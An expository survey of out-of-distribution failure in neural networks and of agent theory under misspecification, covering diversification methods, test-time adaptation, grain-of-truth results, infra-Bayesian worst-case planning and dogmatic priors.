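If every head fails at night, the near-optimal set may contain no function that does better, or the heads may differ only over something irrelevant, such as foliage. If the heads agree, only one function may fit P, or the search may have missed the others. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) shows that the performance of these methods depends heavily on the set-up. DivDis worked best when the misleading cue matched the true label for half of the unlabelled examples, while a similar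 method, D-BAT, worked best when the cue was always wrong. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

### Enlarging the network

Suppose a network with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same 20,000 daytime photographs, reaches 96% by day and 58% at night. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, but the smaller network may still have been too small, because the larger one may have the capacity to use shape and still rely on colour. Extra parameters also can't help if the software shrinks each picture so much that the animal's outline disappears.

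If the larger network instead reached 85% at night, the smaller one might have been misspecified, or the larger one might tend to learn different features. Widening the sorting transformer, for example, changed which algorithm it learned, even though the narrow model could already sort. Training the smaller network on both day and night photographs would help show which explanation is right.

Greater size can also make a correct solution less stable. Abudy and colleagues let a search algorithm add units to a correct network for a toy fragment of English, without penalizing size below a ceiling. The resulting network had three times the description length and fitted the training data 4% better than the correct one, but its test loss was 39% above the optimum.

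### A separate test for structural conflict

If a network works at night, the class contains a solution, but the class contains one in both a selection failure and a structural conflict. To tell them apart, the researchers must check whether the network that works on Q performs measurably worse on held-out data from P.

The colour-blind network is 94% accurate by day and the original is 95% accurate. Suppose the two disagree on 5% of daytime photographs. With 1,000 held-out photographs, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so the one-point gap could be chance. With 10,000, it is 0.2 points, and the gap is almost certainly real. Whether the gap counts as a conflict then depends on the tolerance.

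If the colour-blind network had reached only 85% by day, a conflict would seem likely, but another network might still do well in both settings. Finding one network that works on Q and falls within the tolerance on P is enough to refute a full conflict, but failing to find one does not prove a conflict, however many networks are tried.

Comparing many models can help identify the kind of failure. Teney and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P. A vertical line of points suggests underspecification, and a falling line suggests a conflict between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q. A low horizontal line means that no model in the sample does well on Q, which could be due to misspecification or to an inductive bias that all the models share.

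Comparing too narrow a range of models can hide how accuracy on Q changes with accuracy on P. On Camelyon17, the researchers trained linear classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that made each one sensitive to different features. These classifiers covered a wider range than ordinarily trained ones, and their accuracy on Q first rose with accuracy on P and then fell. On Waterbirds, using accuracy on P to choose when to stop training missed the point of highest accuracy on Q.

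### Keeping several hypotheses until deployment

DivDis needs a few labels from Q to choose a head. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a network using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, often by making its predictions more confident. Confidence is usually measured by entropy, which is low when a network gives one answer a high probability. But a 99% probability of deer has the same entropy as a 99% probability of boar, so entropy does not indicate which answer is right. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise lists unreliable self-supervision as a problem for adapting ordinary trained models.

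In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an existing adaptation method, on blurred ImageNet photographs with five random seeds. The runs ended with nearly equal entropies, from 0.241 to 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Adaptation was therefore underspecified too, although it optimized confidence on Q rather than risk on P.

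Their own method adapts three copies of the network's normalization parameters, a small set that rescales the signals inside the network. It penalizes the copies for responding to the same changes in the input and averages their predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent on corrupted ImageNet photographs. SAR is another existing method that adapts a single copy.

| Network and test | No adaptation | SAR | DeYO | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies with penalty |
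|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, one image at a time | 29.9 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Vision transformer, mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
| ResNet-50, mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-50, fog with very unbalanced classes | 33.6 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 15.8 |

For the vision transformer, most of the gain over DeYO came from keeping three copies, and the penalty added less than a point. For ResNet-50, SAR did better with a single copy in both tests shown. In a timing test on 50,000 images, the new method took 351 seconds and DeYO took 134.

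In the fog test, adaptation with three copies reduced accuracy to less than half that of the unadapted network, and low entropy would not have revealed the drop. Agreement between the copies does not rule out failure either, because they share all their other layers. If those layers discard the animal's shape, every copy may confidently label pale infrared animals as deer.

Detecting such a failure requires some outside information, such as labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a statistical test that uses a stream of labelled inputs to raise an alarm when an adapted model's average loss in use exceeds its loss on the original distribution. With labelled night photographs, this test could show that the wildlife network was failing, but not why.

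## What does agent theory say about environments outside the hypothesis class?

Agent theory guarantees accurate predictions for a Bayesian agent only if its prior includes the true environment. Otherwise the agent's beliefs may never converge, and it can keep losing bets it considers favourable. Even if its prior includes the true environment, the agent may make bad decisions because it may never try the actions that would correct its mistakes.

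A Bayesian agent starts with a class of possible environments, each giving probabilities for what the agent will observe after each action. The prior assigns a probability to every environment in the class. After each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that predicted it well and lower the rest. The updated probabilities are called the posterior, and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under it.

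### What a grain of truth guarantees

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth, by a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. With probability 1, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability for any event in the whole future shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof. The theorem requires that any event the agent considers impossible has true probability zero. A grain of truth ensures this, because the agent's probability for an event is at least the event's true probability multiplied by the prior weight of the true environment. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the theorem's condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

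Forecasts of the whole future can converge slowly. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. They initially give heads probabilities of 11% and 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some event in the infinite future still differ by 23 points. Both priors are spread over all possible biases, so they give the exact value of 65% probability zero, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply. A different theorem shows that these observers' forecasts converge, so a learner doesn't always need a strict grain of truth.

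For an agent that acts, the theorem covers only the observations that follow from the actions it takes.

### Why an agent inside its world lacks a grain of truth

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent's hypothesis class does not contain its true environment (the agent has no "grain of truth"), partly because the agent is too small to model its world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, gave a computational version of this argument in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation than the agent does. None of them can therefore describe a world that includes the agent.

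Self-reference is a second obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road whose builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. Rock-paper-scissors leads to a similar paradox if both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance.

Randomness can resolve these paradoxes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random whenever a definite answer would contradict itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses such devices to define a class of environments in which Bayesian agents have a grain of truth even when they face equally powerful Bayesian agents. Self-reference alone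 therefore doesn't rule out a grain of truth. But these agents need unlimited computing power, so the problem of size remains.

Demski and Garrabrant add the caveat that a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions of its world, yet be able to work out their consequences only roughly. The agent would have the right hypothesis in one sense, but it couldn't calculate the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, which Bayes' rule requires.

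### Where a misspecified posterior goes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no hypothesis is true and the observations are independent draws from one source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, much as a misspecified regression converges to the closest line. Closest means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much richer classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

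Several hypotheses may tie for closest, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles among them. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses a fair coin observed by an agent that considers only biased ones. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. About 94% of the time, the agent will be more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. As the flips continue, it will repeatedly switch from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other.

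An equal mixture of the two hypotheses would give the correct probabilities for the fair coin, but Bayes' rule doesn't keep the agent's weights on them equal. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes another updating rule that converges to the closest mixture of the hypotheses instead of the closest single one.

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating* (Shalizi, 2009) extends Berk's result to observations that depend on one another. The extension assumes that the true process is ergodic, meaning roughly that its long-run statistics settle down. Kosoy considers this assumption unrealistic for the world at large.

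Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence outside its hypothesis class. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The agent assumes the flips come from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and at first it considers every bias equally likely. It therefore follows Laplace's rule of succession, so after h heads in N flips it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) of being heads.

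After five runs there have been 21 heads and 10 tails, so the probability of another head is 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every long run, the rule assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and it keeps favouring that outcome for about the first third of the next run. The mistaken stretches therefore get longer as the runs do. In the run of 1,024 flips, for example, the forecast favours the wrong side for the first 341.

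If heads and tails had alternated, the same rule would have converged to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best a fixed bias can do. When the runs double in length, no single bias remains the best approximation.

### A bet that always looks favourable

Misspecification can also cost an agent money in every round of a game. Suppose each round has two new yes-or-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. An opponent who knows the true answers and can predict how the player would answer each question chooses which one to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or pass. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

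Suppose that under all of the player's hypotheses, its answers have no influence on which question it gets. It must assign a probability of at least one half to either yes or no, so the better bet appears to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and the player always bets. But it would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time the opponent asks one that it will get wrong. The player therefore loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 a round.

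Experience may not help the player. If it notices that it is usually wrong, it may conclude that the opposite answers would win, but the opponent can predict that change too. The player has no hypothesis on which it loses three bets in four however it answers. If it gave this hypothesis a prior probability of one in 1,000 and otherwise expected even chances, it would stop betting after about 36 rounds on average. The failure therefore comes from the hypothesis class rather than Bayes' rule, and adding one fairly crude hypothesis would fix it.

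### Matching the best hypothesis in the class

One response to misspecification is to guarantee the learner's performance only relative to the best hypothesis in the class. Researchers call the hypotheses "experts" and define the learner's regret as its total loss minus the best expert's. A regret bound limits this difference even if no expert is right.

For prediction, Bayes' rule provides such a bound. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the learner's total log loss can never exceed an expert's by more than log(1/w), where w is the expert's prior weight. An expert with a prior weight of one in 1,000 can therefore beat the learner by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is and whatever process produced it.

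Laplace's rule has a similar guarantee. After N flips, its total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most log₂(N + 1) bits, which is 5 bits for 31 flips and about 20 for a million. The rule can satisfy this bound and still predict badly if every expert in its class, meaning every fixed bias, is poor. On the first 31 flips of the doubling sequence, Laplace's rule loses about 30.4 bits and the best fixed bias loses 28.1, but someone who always predicted a repeat of the previous flip would have been wrong only four times.

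Guarantees are harder to obtain for actions, because actions change what happens next. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 assessment of the field, describes two environments. In one, going left on the first move leads to permanent reward and going right leads to permanent punishment. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy has low regret in both, so researchers usually restrict the hypothesis class to environments without such traps.

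Low regret throughout the hypothesis class doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour outside it. Suppose an agent's hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the current action and chance. One action carries a penalty of 1 and the other carries none. Consider a policy that takes the penalized action as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then switches permanently to the other action. If the observations are fair coin flips, this policy takes the penalized action only twice on average, and its regret is small in every other bandit too. But in an environment where the observations always follow the pattern, it takes the penalized action forever. The regret bound doesn't rule out this policy, just as good performance on held-out data from P doesn't rule out that a network has learned a shortcut instead of the true feature.

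### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis is that every other bit is zero. The set contains all distributions with that property, so the hypothesis makes no predictions about the remaining bits, which may be too complex for any program to predict. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to those bits too.

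The agent has a prior over such sets and learns which of them fit its observations. It judges a plan by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, as if an adversary, whom researchers call Murphy, had chosen that distribution. If the true environment belongs to the set, this value is a lower bound on the plan's expected reward.

In the betting game, the set can include every way the opponent might choose the question. For any pair of answers the player might give, the player loses $0.475 on average under some distribution in the set. Passing always gives zero, so the player passes. This depends on the opponent being able to predict the answers. A player with a private coin could answer at random and gain $0.05 a round on average.

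Worst-case planning complicates learning, because an agent that updates each distribution separately can abandon a good plan halfway through. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel and Kosoy wrote under the online names Diffractor and Vanessa, illustrates this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly a good choice, so the table gives the expected reward for each choice after heads, calculated before the flip.

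| What the agent says after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only the remaining rewards could earn 1 or 0 from either choice, so it has no reason to follow its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and adding these amounts to the later rewards. The agent then reaches the same decision before and after the flip.

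*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one decision to the next. In an environment with uncertainty to which it could assign no probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. This result is encouraging but not surprising, because the method optimizes worst-case performance.

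### How strong are the guarantees?

The 2023 assessment concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are so far "pretty weak". Agents can learn some broad classes of hypotheses, including infra-bandits, which give a range of probabilities for each observation instead of a single value. But an agent can have low regret on such a class and still behave foolishly.

To see why, suppose that the agent loses 10 points each time it observes a 1 and 1 point each time it takes the wrong action. Consider again the policy that takes the wrong action as long as the observations alternate. If Murphy is free to choose the observations, alternating them makes the agent lose an average of 6 points a turn, 5 from the observations and 1 from the wrong action. Showing a 1 every turn makes it lose 10. Murphy therefore never produces the alternating pattern, and the policy has low regret under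 every hypothesis in the class. But in a real environment where the observations happened to alternate, the agent would keep taking the wrong action.

Sets of distributions help in some cases where single distributions fail. One example is a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No finite-state model produces this sequence exactly, but a simple infra-Bayesian hypothesis captures much of it by requiring a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and allowing either value elsewhere. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can show a 1 at two thirds of positions, while the square-free pattern has a 1 at about 61%. Murphy therefore gives up only about 0.6 a turn by following the pattern, and gains 1 if this tricks the agent into the wrong action. A low-regret agent cannot be tricked this way, because a policy with that weakness would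 have high regret.

The remaining weakness is that the regret bound doesn't limit what the agent does when things go better than any of its hypotheses can explain. The assessment describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns it but has no hypothesis to explain a run of good luck. Such an agent may touch the stove. A class with enough detailed hypotheses would prevent this, but nobody has shown how detailed they must be.

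Ordinary Bayesian prediction also does better outside its class than Kosoy's example might suggest. The same assessment describes a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable sequences and assigns higher probability to those that short programs produce. If every second bit is the same and the rest follow a pattern that no program can compute, a predictor with this prior still learns to predict the regular bits. Whether this holds when the regular bits are noisy is an open question. The theorem doesn't show that an agent would act well, because it is only about prediction.

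Since 2023, researchers have proved more precise bounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm for bandits and upper and lower bounds on its regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems in which a hypothesis predicts the result of only one recommended action in each situation. These bounds measure regret against the worst case that a hypothesis allows, so they still require the true environment to fit one of the hypotheses. This requirement is much easier to meet when a hypothesis only has to describe part of the world.

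### False beliefs about actions the agent never tries

An agent can act badly forever even if its prior contains the true environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power and a prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it.

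The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and this punishing environment has about 99% of the weight. The agent then expects deviating to earn at most about 0.01, so it follows the policy as long as it expects that to earn more. While it does, the punishing environment and the normal alternatives predict the same observations, so the 99% weight never falls.

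Such an agent can do worse than chance. If it receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its chosen policy is right about every third bit, its average reward is 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. Its predictions about its own future rewards still converge to the truth, and its false beliefs concern only what would happen if it acted differently.

This is agent theory's form of underspecification. The agent's history corresponds to P, and the results of untried actions correspond to Q. Many environments fit the history equally well, and the prior is the inductive bias that decides between them. Unlike most supervised learners, the agent influences its own data, because its beliefs determine its actions and its actions determine the data. A false belief can therefore prevent the agent from ever collecting the evidence against it.

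Leike and Hutter's result applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, with some exceptions. For example, an agent that cares only about its next reward still learns to predict sequences, because the threat of later punishment does not affect it. Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior.

Extra exploration can correct the false beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Lattimore's BayesExp, another exploring agent, eventually does as well on average as the best policy would from the situations it reaches, in every computable environment and with any such prior. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be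 extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering an inescapable trap, where the best policy may be easy to learn.

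## Do the results on non-realizability carry over to deep-learning agents?

The results carry over only in part. No deep-learning agent can represent its whole world exactly, so impossibility proofs for learners with this limitation apply to it too. But the standard guarantees do little to prevent selection failures, in which the network could have learned a solution that works on Q but training produced a different one.

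### What counts as a network's hypothesis class?

Agent theory assumes that the hypothesis class is fixed before any data arrive. For a Bayesian agent, the class is the list of environments in its prior. A neural network has no such list, and at least three things could serve as its hypothesis class.

The broadest set contains every function that the network can express with some choice of weights. It depends only on the architecture. The proof that one-layer transformers cannot compute parity on long strings applies to this set.

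The functions that training can reach form a smaller set. Classical learning theory often overlooks the difference. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that the field's fundamental theorem, which relates the number of examples a learner needs to the richness of its class, ignores computing time. A naive version of the method behind the theorem checks every hypothesis, while gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the best one. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Will Petillo that a network provably cannot always learn, in any feasible time, what another network computes. Networks do succeed on many real problems, perhaps because they learn some class that captures much of the world, but nobody has described that class mathematically except in very simple cases.

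The class could also be the set of world models that a trained agent considers while it runs, with its weights frozen. A language model given a few ambiguous examples may behave as if it were weighing two rules, and further examples can make it favor one. These world models come closest to a prior in agent theory, but researchers have no general way to list them.

The choice between expressible and reachable functions can change the diagnosis, as some earlier cases show.

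| Case | Can the weights express a solution that works on Q? | Did training reach one? |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, long parity strings | No | No |
| Sorting transformer, both layers starting at 0.010 | Yes | In 26% of copies |
| Sorting transformer, first layer starting at 0.012 | Yes | In no copy |
| CoinRun agent, coin always at the end | Yes | With no reported seed |

Slightly larger initial weights in the first layer prevented the sorting transformer from learning the better algorithm. This is a selection failure if the model class includes every function the weights can express, but misspecification if it includes only the functions that training can reach. If the class is limited to what training can reach, moving 2% of the coins in CoinRun would enlarge the agent's class without changing its network. A class that depends on the training data doesn't fit the theorems, which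 assume a fixed class while the data vary. The class of all expressible functions is therefore a better fit for most of the theorems.

Under the third meaning, both diagnoses can be right about the same agent. Shah and colleagues' agent kept following an unreliable partner even though it could observe its own penalties. It behaved like a Bayesian agent that has no hypothesis in which a partner can be wrong. If its weights could have expressed a policy that abandons a bad partner, then training selected the wrong policy, and the resulting agent was misspecified in use.

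### The argument that non-realizability is unavoidable

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, argues that realizability is extremely unrealistic for agents in the real world. Besides the point that an agent cannot exactly model a world that contains it, Gelb mentions self-modification and dealings with other agents. A system that modifies itself needs a model of itself, and that model cannot be perfect. Two agents cannot both have perfect models of each other either, because each would then have a perfect model of itself. None of this depends on how an agent learns, so it applies to deep networks as much as to Bayesian agents. (Reflective oracles avoid the paradox about two agents, but they need unlimited computing power.)

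In a comment on Gelb's post, Vinayak Pathak accepted that a learner cannot simulate something more complex than itself but questioned whether learning requires an exact simulation. Pathak's example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A clique is a group of points all joined to one another, and an independent set is a group in which no two points are joined. An unknown function gives the size of either each graph's largest clique or its largest independent set. No known algorithm computes either number efficiently for every graph.

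A learner that can choose which graph to ask about needs only one question. If it asks about a graph of ten points with every pair joined, the answer is 10 if the function gives the size of the largest clique and 1 if it gives the size of the largest independent set. Pathak concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class rather than the complexity of the individual hypotheses.

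A defender of Gelb's position replied that this is true but mostly immaterial, because classes like Pathak's are rare outside contrived examples. The defender finds it extremely implausible that any hypothesis class could meet three conditions at once:

- People can specify it in practice, without already knowing most of what the agent is supposed to learn.
- Learning it is feasible.
- It contains an exact description of the real universe.

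The first condition matters because people build learning systems when they don't know the answers or can't write them all down. So they need a very broad class with little built-in knowledge of the world.

The reply also doesn't mention that the learner in Pathak's example identifies the right function but still can't compute its value for a large, irregular graph. An agent usually has to predict what its actions will do, so knowing the right hypothesis helps only if the agent can work out the consequences. Demski and Garrabrant's small agent has the same limit, since it knows the laws of physics but can only roughly calculate what follows from them.

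Deep learning meets the first condition, since a short program can specify an architecture and a training method. It meets the second on many tasks, though this is mostly unproven. It fails the third. The argument is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but it is hard to see how a network could be an exception. Statisticians have long taken a similar view of their own models. Fuchs (2026), in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*, cites Gelman and Shalizi's 2013 remark that misspecification is practically unavoidable.

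How much harm this does depends on the task. A network that tells deer from boar needs only a good rule for turning pictures into labels, and would gain nothing from a description of the universe. An agent that plans over many steps depends on much more of the world, including other agents, so the argument applies more strongly to it.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of brief notes, Kosoy describes a possible way around part of the problem. With enough computing power, a learner's hypothesis class might contain a human mind even if the world at large remained far outside it. By imitating people, the learner could then acquire ways of reasoning that work in environments it cannot represent. Exact emulation of a brain would still take enormous computing power, but Kosoy thinks a rougher imitation might be good enough. Non-realizability could therefore be less damaging for a language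 model that learns from human text. The argument is weaker for agents that also learn from rewards, such as those that learned to make needless web searches, because a reward can favour behaviour that no human showed.

### Is limited data the real problem?

The case against applying the theorems is that many networks fail even though a good hypothesis was available, and a theorem about a missing hypothesis doesn't describe such a failure. Readers of Steinhardt's post on misspecification debated a version of this point.

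One of Steinhardt's examples is a model that predicts which drink a customer will buy but has no record of the outdoor temperature. People tend to prefer cold drinks on warm days, so the model may treat a recorded variable that correlates with temperature as a cause of that preference. For example, if the shop is busier on warm days, the model will predict strong demand for cold drinks during a crowded winter sale.

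In this case, crowd size is a shortcut feature because the temperature was not recorded. Using crowd size improves predictions on P, so there is a structural conflict, and misspecification is the underlying cause. Recording the temperature would remove the conflict, as long as the shop is sometimes quiet on warm days or crowded on cold ones.

One reader objected that limited data, not misspecification, causes the model to draw wrong conclusions. In the reader's toy example, the class contained the truth and the model fitted every training point. It classified ordinary inputs well but did poorly when an adversary could alter them. The reader thought that having too few examples is a problem even for a well-specified model, but that having plenty of examples with too little variety could mislead only a misspecified one.

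Only the first half of this account is right. Lack of variety in the training data is also a problem for well-specified models, such as the regression on both pounds and kilograms, and it is the usual source of underspecification. More varied data doesn't fix every misspecified model either, since no straight line fits a whole parabola well.

Another commenter asked whether the adversary's changes were themselves a misspecification. The answer depends on what the hypotheses describe. If they are rules for labelling inputs, and the right rule still labels the changed inputs correctly, the class is not misspecified. If they describe the whole world, including where the inputs come from, then a learner that assumes independent draws from one source has no hypothesis that describes an adversary. The same failure can therefore count as choosing the wrong classifier or as a gap in an agent's beliefs.

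Another comment objected that a system capable of scientific research would not keep fitting a line to an obvious parabola, but would try other kinds of curve until one appeared well specified. People already work this way. Fuchs gives the example of a model relating Americans' votes to their incomes, which started with a different baseline for each state. After repeated failures to fit, later versions also let the effect of income vary by state or change direction.

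But this process starts only when the model visibly misfits the data. When the truth is y = |x| and every training input is positive, the line y = x fits perfectly, so the learner has no reason to consider other curves. Even if it did, the data would not determine whether the line should continue below zero or turn upwards there. The ability to switch classes therefore removes misspecification that shows up on P, leaving largely underspecification.

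### Guarantees that a shortcut can satisfy

A best-in-class guarantee on P ensures only that the returned hypothesis belongs to the near-optimal set at some tolerance. It does not determine which member of the set is returned, so a selection failure can still occur.

Adding realizability doesn't help. A standard theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook covers a class of N hypotheses that contains one with no errors on P. With probability 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class that fits all of ln(N/δ)/ε examples has an error of at most ε on P. For a million hypotheses, a maximum error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, that is ln(10⁸)/0.01, or about 1,840 examples.

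In the noise-free version of the coloured shapes, the colour rule fits any number of examples, including 1,840. A learner that returns the colour rule satisfies the theorem but misclassifies half of the objects on Q, even though the shape rule makes the problem realizable on both P and Q.

A learner is protected here by identification, meaning that the training data leave only one candidate model. Ge and colleagues' result for maximum likelihood under covariate shift assumes identification as well as a correctly specified model class, but large networks rarely meet the identification assumption.

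Theorems about misspecification can still be relevant to how training selects among hypotheses. When the model class lacks a hypothesis, as in Amortila and colleagues' construction, the remaining ones can be nearly tied as a result, and training then selects a bad one, even when misspecification itself accounts for little of the loss.

### Regret bounds and feedback after the shift

Regret bounds in agent theory can cover a distribution shift because each hypothesis describes everything the agent will ever observe, including what it observes after the shift. The agent may start out wrong, but it eventually corrects itself in response to its losses.

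Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the colour rule a prior weight of 99.9% and the shape rule 0.1%, and assumes that whichever rule is true is right 95% of the time. The two rules always agree during training, so the weights never change. After the shift, the learner sees a round blue object, on which the rules disagree. It predicts from the object's colour and is wrong. Seeing the correct label multiplies the odds in favour of shape by 0.95/0.05 = 19. These odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 19 to 999 after the first mismatched object, 361 to 999 after the second and 6,859 to 999 after the third, so the learner gets the first three wrong and all later ones right.

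If the learner never receives the correct labels, the odds stay at 1 to 999 and it keeps getting half of the objects wrong. Many networks operate under these conditions, with frozen weights and no reward signal. Unlabelled inputs are a poor substitute for labels, since the adaptation runs had very different accuracy despite nearly equal entropy.

Even with feedback, a network may recover more slowly than the Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner still gave the shape rule a small weight, whereas gradient descent returns a single set of parameters, which may have no useful representation of shape. The network would then have to learn that feature from new examples. Even three mistakes could be too many for an agent, because a regret bound on predictions does not protect against an action that the agent cannot undo.

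### Worst-case planning over several hypotheses

An agent can also avoid relying on a single hypothesis that may be wrong. It can keep a set of hypotheses that fit the training data and pick the plan with the best worst-case result across the set. This needs no feedback after the shift.

Suppose a right answer about a coloured shape earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10, and passing earns 0. On Q, a network that relies on colour averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 points per object. An agent that keeps both rules answers when they agree and passes when they don't, so it averages 0.5. An agent that used only the shape rule would average 1, which is 0.5 more, because it would also answer correctly when the rules disagree.

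The agent's score falls quickly as the number of candidate rules grows. Suppose that five more features, such as size and background, also matched the label in training and vary independently at random on Q. The seven rules now all agree on only one object in 64. With a penalty of 10, answering when even one rule disagrees is too risky, so the agent passes 98% of the time and averages less than 0.02 points. If the candidates included every function that fits the training data, at least two would disagree about any given unfamiliar object, so the agent would pass on all unfamiliar objects.

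Retraining with new seeds won't produce a useful set of models if every copy learns the colour rule. Researchers need a method that searches for models that disagree, as DivDis does.

Worst-case planning can also deal with a missing hypothesis if the agent describes part of the world and leaves the rest open, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do. It is therefore the only approach here that addresses both kinds of failure without new data, but it needs a set of possibilities wide enough to include the truth and narrow enough to let the agent act. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems far simpler than reading photographs or browsing the web.

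### Can a theory of ideal agents explain a particular network?

A more basic objection is that theories of ideal agents have almost no consequences for agents anyone can build. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection in a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's series, and then published it separately as *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018).

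The objection applies to many theories of rationality, which recommend evaluating every strategy a real agent could carry out and following the best, or an average weighted by performance. But this search is usually too demanding for a real agent to carry out. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, for example, averages over all computable predictors but is not itself computable. Any average that a computer can calculate is just one of the programs being averaged. According to nostalgebraist, such a theory therefore describes only the extra benefit of a search that nobody can perform. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as a committee of all possible players, weighted by their past results, without even approximately consulting such a committee.

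A trained network is also a single strategy. Knowing that an ideal learner would do as well as the best network of a given size doesn't explain why this particular network uses colour.

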